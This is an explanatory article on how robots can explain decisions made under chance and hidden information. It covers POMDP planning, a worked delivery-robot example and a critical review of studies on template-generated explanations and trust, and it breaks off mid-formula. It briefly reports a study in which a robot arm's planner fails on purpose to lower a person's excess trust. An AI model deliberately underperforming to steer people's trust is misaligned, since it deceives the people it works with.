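# How Robots Can Explain Decisions Made Under Chance and Partial Observation

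## How a robot plans when outcomes are random and facts are hidden

Explainable robotics studies how a robot can explain its actions to people. It belongs to the wider field of explainable artificial intelligence, whose early methods dealt mostly with single judgements, such as the label a neural network gives to a picture. A robot makes a chain of decisions, each depending on earlier ones and limiting later ones. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview for the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence, Baier, Keane and colleagues point out that the early methods transfer badly to such chains. They may show which features of the input led to an action without showing how the action serves the longer-term goal.

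Explaining a decision is even harder when the robot acts on incomplete knowledge, as most robots do. Wheels slip, cameras produce errors, and a door that was open an hour ago may now be shut. Planners, the programs that choose a robot's actions, commonly represent this uncertainty with probabilities, and few people can follow a long probability calculation. An explanation still has to start from that calculation, because it contains the reasons for the robot's choice.

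### Random outcomes: the Markov decision process

The basic model for planning with random outcomes is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by four components. The *states* are the facts about the world that matter for the decision, and the *actions* are what the robot can do. The *transition model*, or dynamics, written T(s, a, s′), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The *reward* function R(s, a) scores each action in each state, with negative rewards for using resources such as time or energy. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

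In an MDP, the robot may be very unsure what its actions will do, but it always knows what state it is in. Its plan is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state. A fixed list of actions would rarely run as intended, since one wheel slip could make the rest useless.

Planners compare policies by *expected value*, the average result of a choice with each outcome weighted by its probability. The value of following policy π from state s is

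V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, it is the reward now plus the average value of wherever the robot lands next. The discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. A standard method of solution, value iteration, works backwards: it finds the best action with one step left, uses those values to find the best action with two steps left, and continues until the values hardly change. The robot then takes the action with the highest value. So the literal answer to "why did you do that?" is that one average was larger than another.

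### Hidden facts: the partially observable case

Robots seldom know their state this exactly. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot moving through a large office building, which sometimes overshoots its turns and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) handles such cases by adding two components to the MDP. These are a set of observations and an *observation model* O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of sensor reading o when action a has brought the robot to state s′. A robot that reacted only to its latest reading would do the same thing at every junction that looks alike, so it needs a memory. In a POMDP, that memory is the *belief*, the probability the robot assigns to each possible state given all its past actions and observations.

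Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′, after every action and reading:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ P(o | a, b)

The sum over the old states s uses the transition model to turn the old belief into a prediction of the state after the action. Multiplying by O gives more weight to states in which the reading was likely. The division only makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

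Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with four cells in a row. The third is the goal and the only one the robot can recognise. The robot starts with a probability of one third on each of the other cells and tries to move east, which succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes it west. After one move without seeing the goal, its probabilities for cells one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Not seeing the goal is also evidence, which a person will miss if they hear only a list of what the robot saw.

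A POMDP policy assigns actions to beliefs because acting on the most probable state is not always enough. For example, the office robot may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but not know which. It should then perhaps read a sign before going anywhere. For a small number of steps, one can draw the policy as a *policy tree*, with an action at the root, a branch for each possible observation, and the next action at the end of each branch.

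The belief contains all the past information that matters for the next choice, so the planner doesn't need the earlier observations. But the figure 0.74 doesn't show which observations led to it, so the robot has to log them separately to be able to answer "What makes you think so?"

The number of policy trees also grows quickly with each step planned. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, illustrate the methods with the Tiger problem, in which an agent can listen or open one of two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Three actions and two possible sounds give 27 trees of two steps, 2,187 of three steps and more than 14 million of four. Planners can discard most trees as inferior, but Lauri and colleagues still say exact methods can handle only up to a few dozen states. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes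 (POMDPs) and Robotics*, credits approximate solvers based on sampling with making POMDPs practical for many real robots. Many solvers are online planners, which compute an action for the current belief only and plan again after the next observation, so a robot that uses one has no complete policy for an explanation to draw on.

### A delivery robot and a door

For example, a robot might carry deliveries across a building by one of two corridors. The long corridor always takes 5 minutes. The short corridor has a door that is open with probability 0.7. If the door is open, the trip takes 1 minute, unless the robot runs into a crowd, which happens 20% of the time and makes the trip 6 minutes. If the door is shut, the trip takes 10 minutes. The robot can also stop and check the door with its camera, which takes half a minute. The camera reports "open" 90% of the time when the door is open and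 20% of the time when it is shut.

With the door open, the short corridor averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 minutes. Going straight there averages 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 minutes, which is less than the long corridor's 5. The comparison depends on the robot's belief b, the probability it assigns to the door being open. The short corridor averages 2b + 10(1 − b) minutes, which is less than 5 when b is above 0.625.

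If the robot looks, it gets the reading "open" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, which raises its belief from 0.70 to 0.63 ÷ 0.69, or 0.91. It gets the reading "shut" with probability 0.31, which lowers its belief to 0.07 ÷ 0.31, or 0.23. Because these beliefs lie on opposite sides of 0.625, the robot should take the short corridor after "open", at an average of 2.70 minutes, and the long one after "shut". The whole plan averages 0.5 + 0.69 × 2.70 + 0.31 × 5 = 3.91 minutes.

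Looking first is the best of the three plans by about half a minute. The information saves 0.99 minutes and takes 0.5 to get, which agrees with the rule in Kaelbling and colleagues that gathering information makes sense only when its value exceeds what is spent to get it. A second look would not be worth the time, at least if the camera's errors are independent from one look to the next. After a first reading of "shut", a second reading of "open" would bring the belief back to only 0.57, so neither result of the second look could change the route. After a first reading of "open", the second look would save 0.07 minutes on average and take 0.5.

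Under the best plan, a trip can go in five ways:

| Camera reading | True situation | Route | Total time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "open" | door open, no crowd | short | 1.5 min | 50.4% |
| "open" | door open, crowd | short | 6.5 min | 12.6% |
| "open" | door shut | short | 10.5 min | 6.0% |
| "shut" | door open | long | 5.5 min | 7.0% |
| "shut" | door shut | long | 5.5 min | 24.0% |

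### Chance, hidden facts and ignorance of the dynamics

The crowd is a case of *outcome randomness*, which the technical literature calls aleatoric uncertainty. Even if the robot saw the door perfectly and knew every probability exactly, it still would not know whether it would meet people this time. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that reaches a slightly different speed each time the same force accelerates it.

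The door is a *hidden fact*. It is already open or shut when the robot sets out, and the figure of 0.7 describes what the robot knows about it. The robot can change that figure by looking at the door, but it learns nothing about the crowd by doing so.

*Model uncertainty*, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about the transition probabilities themselves. Suppose the robot estimates a 20% chance of meeting a crowd because it met one on two of ten earlier trips. The true frequency could easily be 10% or 40%, and more trips would improve the estimate. Badings and colleagues give the example of a car whose mass engineers know only to be between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. The range alone gives no reason to consider any particular mass likely, and weighing the car more accurately would narrow the range.

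Many authors use two categories of uncertainty where this section uses three. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) separates epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it cannot. The door fits awkwardly into that scheme, because one glance may reveal its state, yet the robot can be ignorant of that state while knowing the dynamics perfectly. Badings and colleagues count partial observability that comes from measurement noise as aleatoric. Stanford's institute for human-centred artificial intelligence (HAI) presents a finer list from a textbook on decision-making: uncertainty about the effects of one's own actions, about the state of the environment, about how others will respond, and about the model. The finer division is more useful for explanation, because a listener who wants to know whether the robot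 could have done better needs to know whether a look, more experience, or nothing at all would have helped.

The boundaries depend on how engineers set up the problem. If they are unsure which of several MDPs is right, they can add a hidden state variable that identifies the true one, which turns ignorance of the dynamics into a hidden fact in a POMDP. Alternatively, they can keep a range for each probability and choose the policy with the best worst case. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) treats the transition probabilities as random variables and evaluates a policy by applying a risk measure to its return. For the delivery robot, the choice of method would make little difference, because looking first is the best plan for any crowd frequency between 10% and 40%, though its average time ranges from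 3.6 to 4.5 minutes.

### Why the behaviour puzzles people

Someone watching the delivery robot sees none of this arithmetic, only a machine that has a job to do and stands still for half a minute. Lauri and colleagues give a similar example of a driverless car that slows down at a junction without signals to learn what pedestrians and other drivers intend, and may reach its goal sooner as a result. To a bystander, slowing down can look like hesitation or a fault.

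The planner does not label such a pause as information gathering. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, since nearly every action does both. Stopping to ask a question also delays the robot, and driving forward may reveal a dead end if the robot crashes into it. To establish that the robot stopped in order to look, one has to calculate the value of the stop without the reading. Here, the same half-minute stop with the camera off would be worse than not stopping, because it would raise the average from 4.4 minutes to 4.9.

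Even under the best plan, chance makes 49.6% of trips take longer than the 5 minutes the long corridor would have taken. Most of these take only half a minute longer, but in 6% of all trips the robot looks, goes ahead and meets a shut door, and in another 7% it looks at an open door and goes the long way round. Anyone who sees one of those trips is likely to think the robot chose badly.

Experiments on how people judge other people's decisions give reason to expect this. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 undergraduates 15 descriptions of medical decisions that included the relevant probabilities and the outcome. The students rated the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The decision scored 0.85 on average when the patient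 lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Participants gave the higher rating to the decision that turned out well in 44.3% of 140 matched pairs, and to the one that turned out badly in 9.3%. The sample was small and the decision-makers were human, so the size of the effect may be different for robots.

Baron and Hershey note that an outcome is fair evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, because a bad result makes it more likely that the odds were poor to begin with. People watching a robot that does not explain itself are in this position. Telling them the odds removes this justification for judging by results, but Baron and Hershey's participants knew the odds, and outcomes still swayed them. In some of the studies, Baron and Hershey asked participants whether outcomes should count,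 and those participants felt that they should not.

The plan is also hard to state in advance. Before the robot looks, it can only give a 69% chance of one route and a 31% chance of the other, depending on a reading it has not taken yet. People do seem to care about such branches. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people videos and written accounts of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions that they would want a robot to answer. Participants gave the highest importance ratings to questions about what the robot would do in hypothetical difficulties and how it makes sure that its actions are correct, although they asked these less often than questions about plain details of the task. The "why" questions that most research has focused on had the second-lowest average rating. But the participants were imagining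 a robot in their home, and someone standing behind a stalled robot may well want to know first why it stopped.

### What an explanation has to achieve

An explanation of such a decision has to be understandable to people. It also has to be *faithful*, meaning that the reasons it states are the ones that determined the planner's choice. Meeting one of these requirements makes it harder to meet the other.

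The explanation "At a belief of 0.70, looking first has an expected cost of 3.91, against 4.40 and 5.00" is faithful, but most people would learn nothing from it. "I always stop here, to be safe" is clear but false, because the robot would drive on if a look took two minutes. "The short way is usually quicker, but a shut door would delay me a lot, so a quick look is worth it" is reasonably faithful and clear, even though it leaves out the crowd and every number. A faithfulness check must establish whether such omissions are harmless.

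Han, Allspaw and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Robot Explanation System*, observe that POMDP reasoning is opaque to people because POMDPs are quantitative and the algorithms that solve them are complex. They also draw on a distinction between an explanation that shows how a system works and a *rationale*, which justifies an action in terms natural to a bystander without trying to reveal the algorithm. A rationale can therefore satisfy people without matching anything in the planner. Language models have made that risk more pressing because they can produce a fluent answer to any question. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a model without access to the robot's logs and decision process may make the answer up. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) cautions that even a faithful account, drawn from the robot's internal model, may be of little use to a non-expert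 who pictures the task very differently.

Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, break the job down into four requirements:

1. The robot needs a decision-making space that people can interpret. "Door open" and "take the long corridor" qualify, while raw pixel values and motor commands do not.
2. It has to estimate how the user sees the task and how the user would plan, because in their account an explanation works by correcting the listener's model.
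3. It has to pick out the information that the user needs in order to work out the robot's policy.
4. It has to put that information into words or images that the user can take in.

In one example, a user asks for a cold fizzy drink and sees the robot head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. A useful explanation is that the user's brother drank the cold one that morning, but the robot can choose it only if it has worked out what the user believes is in the refrigerator. Likewise, a colleague who thinks the corridor door is always open needs to hear that it is shut three times in ten, while a colleague who already knows how often it is shut needs only the camera reading.

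The formal model behind these requirements is simpler than a POMDP. Sakai and Nagai let each action in each state lead to one next state at one cost, so the model has no probabilities or beliefs. With chance and hidden facts, an interpretable state has to include something like "probably open", and the robot's estimate of the user has to include the odds the user would give. The robot must also decide which uncertainties to mention and how to word probabilities so that people read them correctly. Baier and colleagues list partial observability, model uncertainty, multiple objectives and constraints among the factors that make a solution harder to communicate. They note that a plan with hundreds of steps is difficult to communicate even without uncertainty.

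## Turning the parts of the planning model into sentences

The most direct way to build an explanation from a planner is to write a sentence for each part of its model. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) did this for POMDPs in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, then tested some of the sentences on people. Earlier researchers had generated explanations from MDPs, which have no belief to report.

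In their scenario, a robot scouts buildings in a foreign town for a human teammate. It has a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical (NBC) weapons, a camera that can detect gunmen, and a microphone that picks up conversations. The robot scans each building and declares it safe or dangerous. The teammate then decides whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear takes about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without the gear is fatal, and the team has to search the whole town again. The robot plans online, so its explanations also concern one decision at a time.

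### Six templates

A template is a sentence that a programmer writes in advance, with gaps that the robot fills in as it works. Wang and colleagues wrote one kind for each part of the model:

| Part of the POMDP | What the robot looks up or computes | Resulting sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The action its policy selects for the current belief | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
| Belief | The probability of one named fact, here that the building is safe | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." |
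| Outcome likelihood | The chance of injury, averaged over the possible states | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured" (on entering without gear) |
| Observation | The latest sensor reading | "My NBC sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." |
| Sensor reliability | How often the sensor misses something that is there | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." |
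| Reward | Whether the expected reward for each goal is positive or negative | A warning of danger, then "The protective gear will slow you down a little." |

The action and observation sentences need no arithmetic because the programmer writes a phrase for each action and each reading. The word "think" in the action sentence is slightly misleading because it sounds like a report of a belief. The robot declares a building safe when that declaration has the higher expected value, which depends on how bad the possible outcomes are as well as how likely they are. If putting on the gear takes one minute and an injury delays the team by twenty, going without gear is better only when the chance of danger is below 5%. A robot that gave less weight to its teammate's health would accept a higher risk and still use the same words.

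The belief sentence comes from the robot's belief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that probability and confidence are different concepts and that they use probability to approximate confidence.

For the outcome sentence, the robot computes

Σ b(s) × Pr(health falls | s, no protection)

where the sum runs over the possible states s. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.33 to danger in the building, and danger always injures an unprotected visitor. The sum is then 0.33 × 1 + 0.67 × 0 = 0.33. In this case, the outcome sentence only repeats the belief sentence from the other side. If danger injured people only half the time, the belief would stay at 0.33 and the chance of injury would fall to about 0.17.

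Averaging in this way combines uncertainty about a hidden fact with randomness in the outcome. A 33% chance of injury could also mean that the robot is certain the danger is present and that such danger injures one visitor in three. Another scan would then be useless, but it could settle the matter if the robot were unsure whether the danger was present. The delivery robot from the previous section has the same problem. After its camera reads "open", its trip has a 27% chance of taking longer than the 5 minutes needed for the long corridor. The crowd accounts for 18 percentage points of that chance, and the possibility that the door is shut accounts for the other 9. A better look at the door could resolve only the uncertainty behind those 9 points.

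The sensor sentence uses the observation model. The robot takes all the states in which gunmen are in the building, adds up the probabilities of every reading other than "gunmen", and divides by the total for all readings:

Σ O(s, a, reading other than "gunmen") ÷ Σ O(s, a, any reading)

Both sums run over those states and all actions, and they weight every state equally, however likely it is at the moment. Suppose a camera misses 10% of gunmen by day and 50% at night, and half of the model's states are night-time ones. The template would give a miss rate of 30% at both noon and midnight. Weighting the states by the robot's belief would correct this.

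Even a correct failure rate can mislead. If one building in five contains gunmen, and the camera misses them 30% of the time but never raises a false alarm, there is a 7% chance that gunmen are inside a building after a clear reading. A listener who hears only the 30% is likely to think the chance is much higher.

To build the reward sentence, the robot computes a separate expected reward for each goal, such as keeping the teammate alive or finishing quickly, and picks one of two prepared phrases for each depending on whether the value is positive or negative. The prepared phrase for a delay includes the words "a little", so a half-hour delay would be described the same way as a one-minute delay. The sentence also omits how the robot weighs a minute against a life, which determines its choice when the goals conflict.

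The method's advantage is that each sentence starts from something in the planner, so the robot can't invent a reason. Wang and colleagues point out that the formats work for any POMDP, although a programmer still has to write the phrases for each new task. But the method has no rule for choosing which of the six sentences a listener needs. In the experiments, the researchers made that choice, and the robot gave the same kind of explanation at every building.

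The templates also cover only the chosen action and the current situation. They would not explain why the delivery robot stops to look at the door, because that explanation requires comparing two plans. Nothing in the templates expresses uncertainty about the model, either. A robot would report a 30% camera failure rate in the same words whether it had estimated the rate from ten trials or ten thousand.

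### The reconnaissance experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the explanations in a browser-based simulation. They recruited 220 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each $10. Each participant worked with one simulated robot through three missions of eight buildings each and filled out a survey after each mission.

Half of the robots were always right. The other half had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so every mistake they made was to call a dangerous building safe. Within each half, Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of message:

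- **No explanation:** the action sentence alone.
- **Two sensors:** the action sentence, the readings of the NBC sensor and the camera, and the reward sentences.
- **Three sensors:** the action sentence and the readings of the NBC sensor, camera and microphone.
- **Confidence:** the action sentence and the belief sentence, for example "I am 78% confident about this assessment."

They ran the study in two waves. The first compared no explanation with a two-sensor explanation, and it seems to be the pilot reported a year earlier in *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015). The two-sensor explanation made people feel that they understood the robot better, but it did not raise their trust or mission success. Wang and colleagues concluded that it gave people nothing to act on. Someone who worked out that the camera was faulty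 still didn't know whether there were gunmen in the next building.

For the second wave, the researchers designed two explanations to help people notice when the robot is wrong. One reports the readings from the camera and the microphone. When the camera misses gunmen, the microphone may still pick up a suspicious conversation, and a listener who hears both readings can notice the conflict. The other reports how confident the robot is that the building is safe. Conflicting readings lower that confidence, so the figure drops when the robot is wrong.

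After exclusions, 202 people remained. These are the averages for those who worked with the unreliable robot:

| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed successfully | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Correct decisions about the gear | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
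| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |

The three-sensor and confidence groups did significantly better than each of the other two groups on mission success, correct decisions and trust. They did not differ significantly from each other on any of these measures. The explanations had no significant effect on how often people followed the robot.

Wang, Pynadath and Hill also reported in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016) that the unreliable robot was wrong in 16.7% of its recommendations, or about four buildings in 24. Someone who always followed its advice would therefore have made the correct decision about 83% of the time. People who received no explanation were correct only 71.9% of the time, so they must have rejected a good deal of sound advice as well as accepting some that was wrong.

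With the reliable robot, explanations had no significant effect on any measure. However, people completed 77.4% of missions without an explanation, 91.7% with three sensor readings and 94.7% with a confidence figure, and groups of 20 to 30 people are too small to rule out a real difference of that size. The share of recommendations that people followed was lower with the confidence figure (87.8%) than without an explanation (93.4%). That difference was not significant either, but "78% confident" could plausibly lead some people to overrule a robot that is right.

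### Information or understanding

The mission results are impressive, but they may not come from people understanding the robot's reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants may have worked out their own rules, such as ignoring the robot when its confidence falls below 75%, or putting on the gear when the microphone picks up unfriendly voices. People can follow such rules without knowing anything about planning. A red light that came on whenever the robot's confidence fell below 75% might have worked equally well, but the experiment did not test this.

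It does support the narrower claim that people can better decide when to overrule the robot if they are told how sure it is of a hidden fact, or are given the readings they need to judge this themselves. A bare "safe" leaves out that information. The two-sensor result shows, however, that accurate sentences about the robot's sensing can leave performance unchanged.

The benefit also depended on the confidence figure dropping at the right moments. The experimenters scripted the sensor readings and gave the robot a working microphone that could contradict the faulty camera. A robot with only the camera would have had no conflicting evidence and might have been confidently wrong. These studies did not check whether a robot's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that needs a separate test.

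Some features of the design weaken the comparison. The successful explanations all came from the second wave, and the groups they beat came from the first, so any difference between the people recruited in the two waves would look like an effect of the explanations. The two-sensor message was also longer and included reward sentences, which the researchers removed from the later messages. The microphone is the obvious explanation for the difference between two and three sensors, but these other factors could account for part of it.

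Another concern is that Wang and colleagues excluded 18people who had skipped survey questions or left the simulation, all of whom had received explanations. Group sizes in the related papers imply that these people were in the three-sensor and confidence groups. If so, those groups lost nearly one in five of the people assigned to them. People who were doing badly may have been more likely to give up.

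But dropouts alone cannot explain the gap in mission success. Wang and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of these groups and report group sizes as small as 18 for three sensors and 19 for confidence. Even if every missing person had failed all three missions, the success rates with the unreliable robot would be about 67% and 74%, compared with 52% for no explanation.

The evidence on understanding is much weaker than the evidence on performance. Participants rated their own understanding on items such as "I understand the robot's decision-making process", and no one tested whether they were right. Those who received only a confidence figure gave an average rating of 5.51, although a percentage doesn't show how the robot reached it. Wang and colleagues call this concerning. They also found that people felt they understood the reliable robot better than the unreliable one, even though both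 gave the same kinds of messages, so the ratings may partly measure how smoothly the work went.

The experiment tested only some of the templates: the belief sentence alone, the observation sentences in two versions, and the reward sentences only together with sensor readings. No group received the outcome sentence or the sensor-reliability sentence. The results therefore concern hidden facts rather than random outcomes. Outcomes involved little randomness anyway, since the gear always worked and entering a dangerous building without protection was always fatal. The study also provides no evidence about how to tell people that the robot's model of the world may be wrong.

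### Later studies by the same group

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* reports results from 140 people in three of the four explanation conditions. Its averages for the unreliable robot are nearly identical to those in the table above, so the samples almost certainly overlap, and the paper should not count as a second confirmation. Its overall averages for felt understanding, 5.96 with confidence figures and 5.52 with sensor readings, were probably swapped, because its separate results for the two robots are both higher with sensor readings, as are the overall averages in the larger paper.

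The paper also reports that people's sense of having understood correlated strongly with trust (r = 0.71) but hardly at all with mission success (r = 0.18). A designer who relied on that sense would learn little about whether the team was performing well.

In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (2017), Wang, Pynadath and colleagues studied how trust changed from mission to mission. The 105 participants appear to be the people who worked with the unreliable robot in the 2016 study, which would make this a new analysis of old data. Trust correlated more strongly with how often people decided correctly than with how often they followed the robot's recommendations (0.54 versus 0.28 by the third mission). The people who reported the most trust were those who ignored a wrong recommendation and then followed the next, correct one.

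The most informative follow-up is *Is It My Looks?* (2018), for which Wang, Pynadath and colleagues recruited 61 new participants at an American military school. Each participant completed eight missions of 15 buildings with a robot that was wrong about three buildings per mission. The robot gave a confidence figure in half of the missions and no explanation in the other half. An injury now carried a three-minute penalty instead of restarting the search, and the team had ten minutes to finish.

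| | No explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Recommendations followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Correctly identified the faulty parts | 41.4% | 27.5% |

Every participant in this study experienced both conditions, which avoids the problem of separate waves, and the results confirm that a confidence figure can improve decisions. The study also tested understanding directly, which the earlier work did not, by asking participants which of the robot's components needed repair. People felt that they understood the robot better when it gave a confidence figure, but they were worse at finding the fault. Wang and colleagues suggest that people with the figure relied on it, while people without it had to work out for themselves what was wrong.

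A low score is not surprising, because the test had only one question and a confidence figure contains no information about individual components. It is harder to dismiss the fact that the score was lower than the one for no explanation. The trade may be worthwhile for a teammate who has to act in the next few seconds. The sensor readings would be more useful to a technician who has to repair the robot, though nobody gave the repair question to people who had received those readings.

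The 2018 robot also shows a limit of taking sentences from the model. Its POMDP did not include the possibility of a broken sensor. If the camera had broken, the robot's sentence about sensor reliability would have matched the model but given the failure rate of a working camera. The researchers proposed adding broken sensors to the model in later work so that the robot could lose confidence in its camera after each mistake.

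In the same study, the robot sometimes admitted a mistake and promised to learn from it, which had no significant effect on people's decisions or overall trust. Participants never saw whether it kept the promise, because they were told to expect a new robot in each mission. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams* (Pynadath, Gurney and Wang, 2022) used a robot that did learn during the mission, by trial and error instead of with a POMDP. According to a later summary in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023), 159 people each searched 45 locations with a learning robot. Those who heard both the reasons for its recommendations and what it had learned from the results made significantly more correct decisions than those who heard only the reasons or neither.

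Gurney and colleagues also re-analysed the 2016 data, and their findings make the trust ratings harder to interpret. Participants with the same version of the robot received the same sequence of right and wrong recommendations, so differences in their results came from their own choices. Yet participants who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent. Each additional correct choice out of 24 was associated with a rating about 0.13 points higher on the seven-point scale, after adjusting for the type of robot and how often people followed its recommendations. This resembles the outcome bias Baron and Hershey found in judgements of medical decisions.

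The same may be true of ratings of the robot's ability, which are the trust figures in the 2016 results. Gurney and colleagues found no significant relationship, but only 78 participants had completed that scale, too few to settle the question.

Wang and colleagues expected explanations to improve understanding, understanding to produce appropriate trust, and trust to improve performance. The later findings fit a different order at least as well, in which a useful warning leads to better decisions, and people then think more highly of the robot because the mission went well.

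As of October 2026, apparently no independent group has replicated this work, and no one has tested these sentences with a physical robot. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reuses the search scenario to compare robot policies in simulation, but does not test explanations.

### Trust that matches the robot's ability

More trust in a robot is not always better. According to *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), people who trust a robot too little stop using it or waste effort checking everything it does, while people who trust it too much rely on it when doing so is unsafe. Designers should therefore aim to match trust to what the robot can do, as *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends. That means showing people who trust the robot too much the conditions under which it may fail,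 and demonstrating its abilities to people who trust it too little.

In the 2016 study, when the explanation included a confidence figure, people rated the unreliable robot's ability 6.15 out of 7 and the perfect robot's 6.18. By this standard, the ratings may show too much trust in the unreliable robot, since the explanation did not improve its camera. They can also be defended under the definition of trust in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. A robot that signals when it may be wrong does help its teammate more than one with the same camera that doesn't. A questionnaire cannot separate these two interpretations, so people's decisions are better evidence.

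In the 2018 results, people shown the confidence figure followed 78.9% of recommendations from a robot that was right 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of well-matched trust, but it also matters which recommendations people reject. Someone who rejected one in five at random would also follow 80% of them, yet would make the correct decision only 68% of the time.

The published averages give an estimate of this if a decision counts as correct whenever the gear matches the actual danger. Without an explanation, people followed about 86% of the robot's correct recommendations and nearly all of its wrong ones. With the confidence figure, they followed about 90% of the correct ones and 35% of the wrong ones. They were then much better at telling good advice from bad, which is what matched trust should mean for a robot whose reliability varies between buildings.

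A robot can also correct people's trust by what it does. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) treats a person's trust as a hidden part of the state in a POMDP, which the robot estimates from the person's behaviour. The paper tests this approach on a table-clearing task with 201 people online and 20 people working with a real robot arm that could not speak. If the arm was unreliable with wine glasses and its partner trusted it too much, the planner could make it fail on purpose with a few bottles before it reached for a glass. A sentence stating the arm's chance of success with the glass would correct that trust without anything being dropped, provided that people believed the sentence and acted on it, which the study did not test.

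People in the Wang experiments had many chances to learn what a low confidence figure meant, because the robot made a mistake every five or six buildings. Most robots that people work with every day will fail far less often. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* identifies the most important case as the person who has become overconfident after many uneventful handovers, which single-session studies cannot capture. Someone who has heard "95% confident" several hundred times without a problem may no longer notice when the robot says 70%.

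## Describing the range of possible outcomes

The delivery robot's best plan, looking at the door first, averages 3.9 minutes, but no single trip takes close to the average. About half of the trips (50.4%) take 1.5 minutes. The rest take 5.5 minutes (31%), 6.5 minutes (12.6%) or 10.5 minutes (6%). Someone who expects the robot in "about four minutes" will see it arrive either about 2.5 minutes early or at least 1.5 minutes late.

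The outcome template in the previous section gives the probability of one bad event. To describe the whole range, the robot has to group the outcomes and tell the listener how often each group occurs. For this plan it could say, "Half the time I get there in a minute and a half. Otherwise it usually takes about six minutes, and one trip in 17 takes more than ten."

Explanations of this kind are rare. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on agents that learn by trial and error. Only 31 explain an action by its expected outcome, and four of those give the probability of reaching some kind of state. One surveyed method summarises the future as a best case, a worst case and a most probable case. This would work poorly for the delivery robot, because its best case, a trip of 1.5 minutes, is also its most probable one. The listener would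 hear about that trip and the worst case of 10.5 minutes, but not about the 43.6% of trips in between.

### Three ways to estimate the chance of success

A robot can simplify the range further by dividing outcomes into success and failure and giving the probability of success. *Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea for reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from rewards by trial and error. For each action in each state, such a robot often stores an *action value*, or Q-value, which is the expected value of taking that action and then following its policy. Most people can't interpret an action value of 0.621, but they are at least familiar with probabilities, such as an 89.7% chance of reaching the table.

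Cruz and colleagues compared three methods in a simulation where a robot crosses several rooms to reach a table. Some doors lead out of the area, and the attempt fails if the robot goes through one.

The most direct way to estimate an action's probability of success is to count outcomes in past episodes, which are complete attempts at the task. During each episode, the robot records every action and the state in which it took that action. If the episode ends at the table, the robot counts a success for each recorded action. The probability is the action's successes in a given state divided by the number of times the robot tried it there. The algorithm published by Cruz and colleagues clears the record at the start of each episode, so it seems to need only two counts per action and state, plus the current record. However, they estimate that the memory needed grows with the number of states,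 actions and episodes and with the length of the episodes, which would rule out the method for most real robots.

The robot can also learn the probability alongside its action values. After each step, it updates its estimate P:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α [φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

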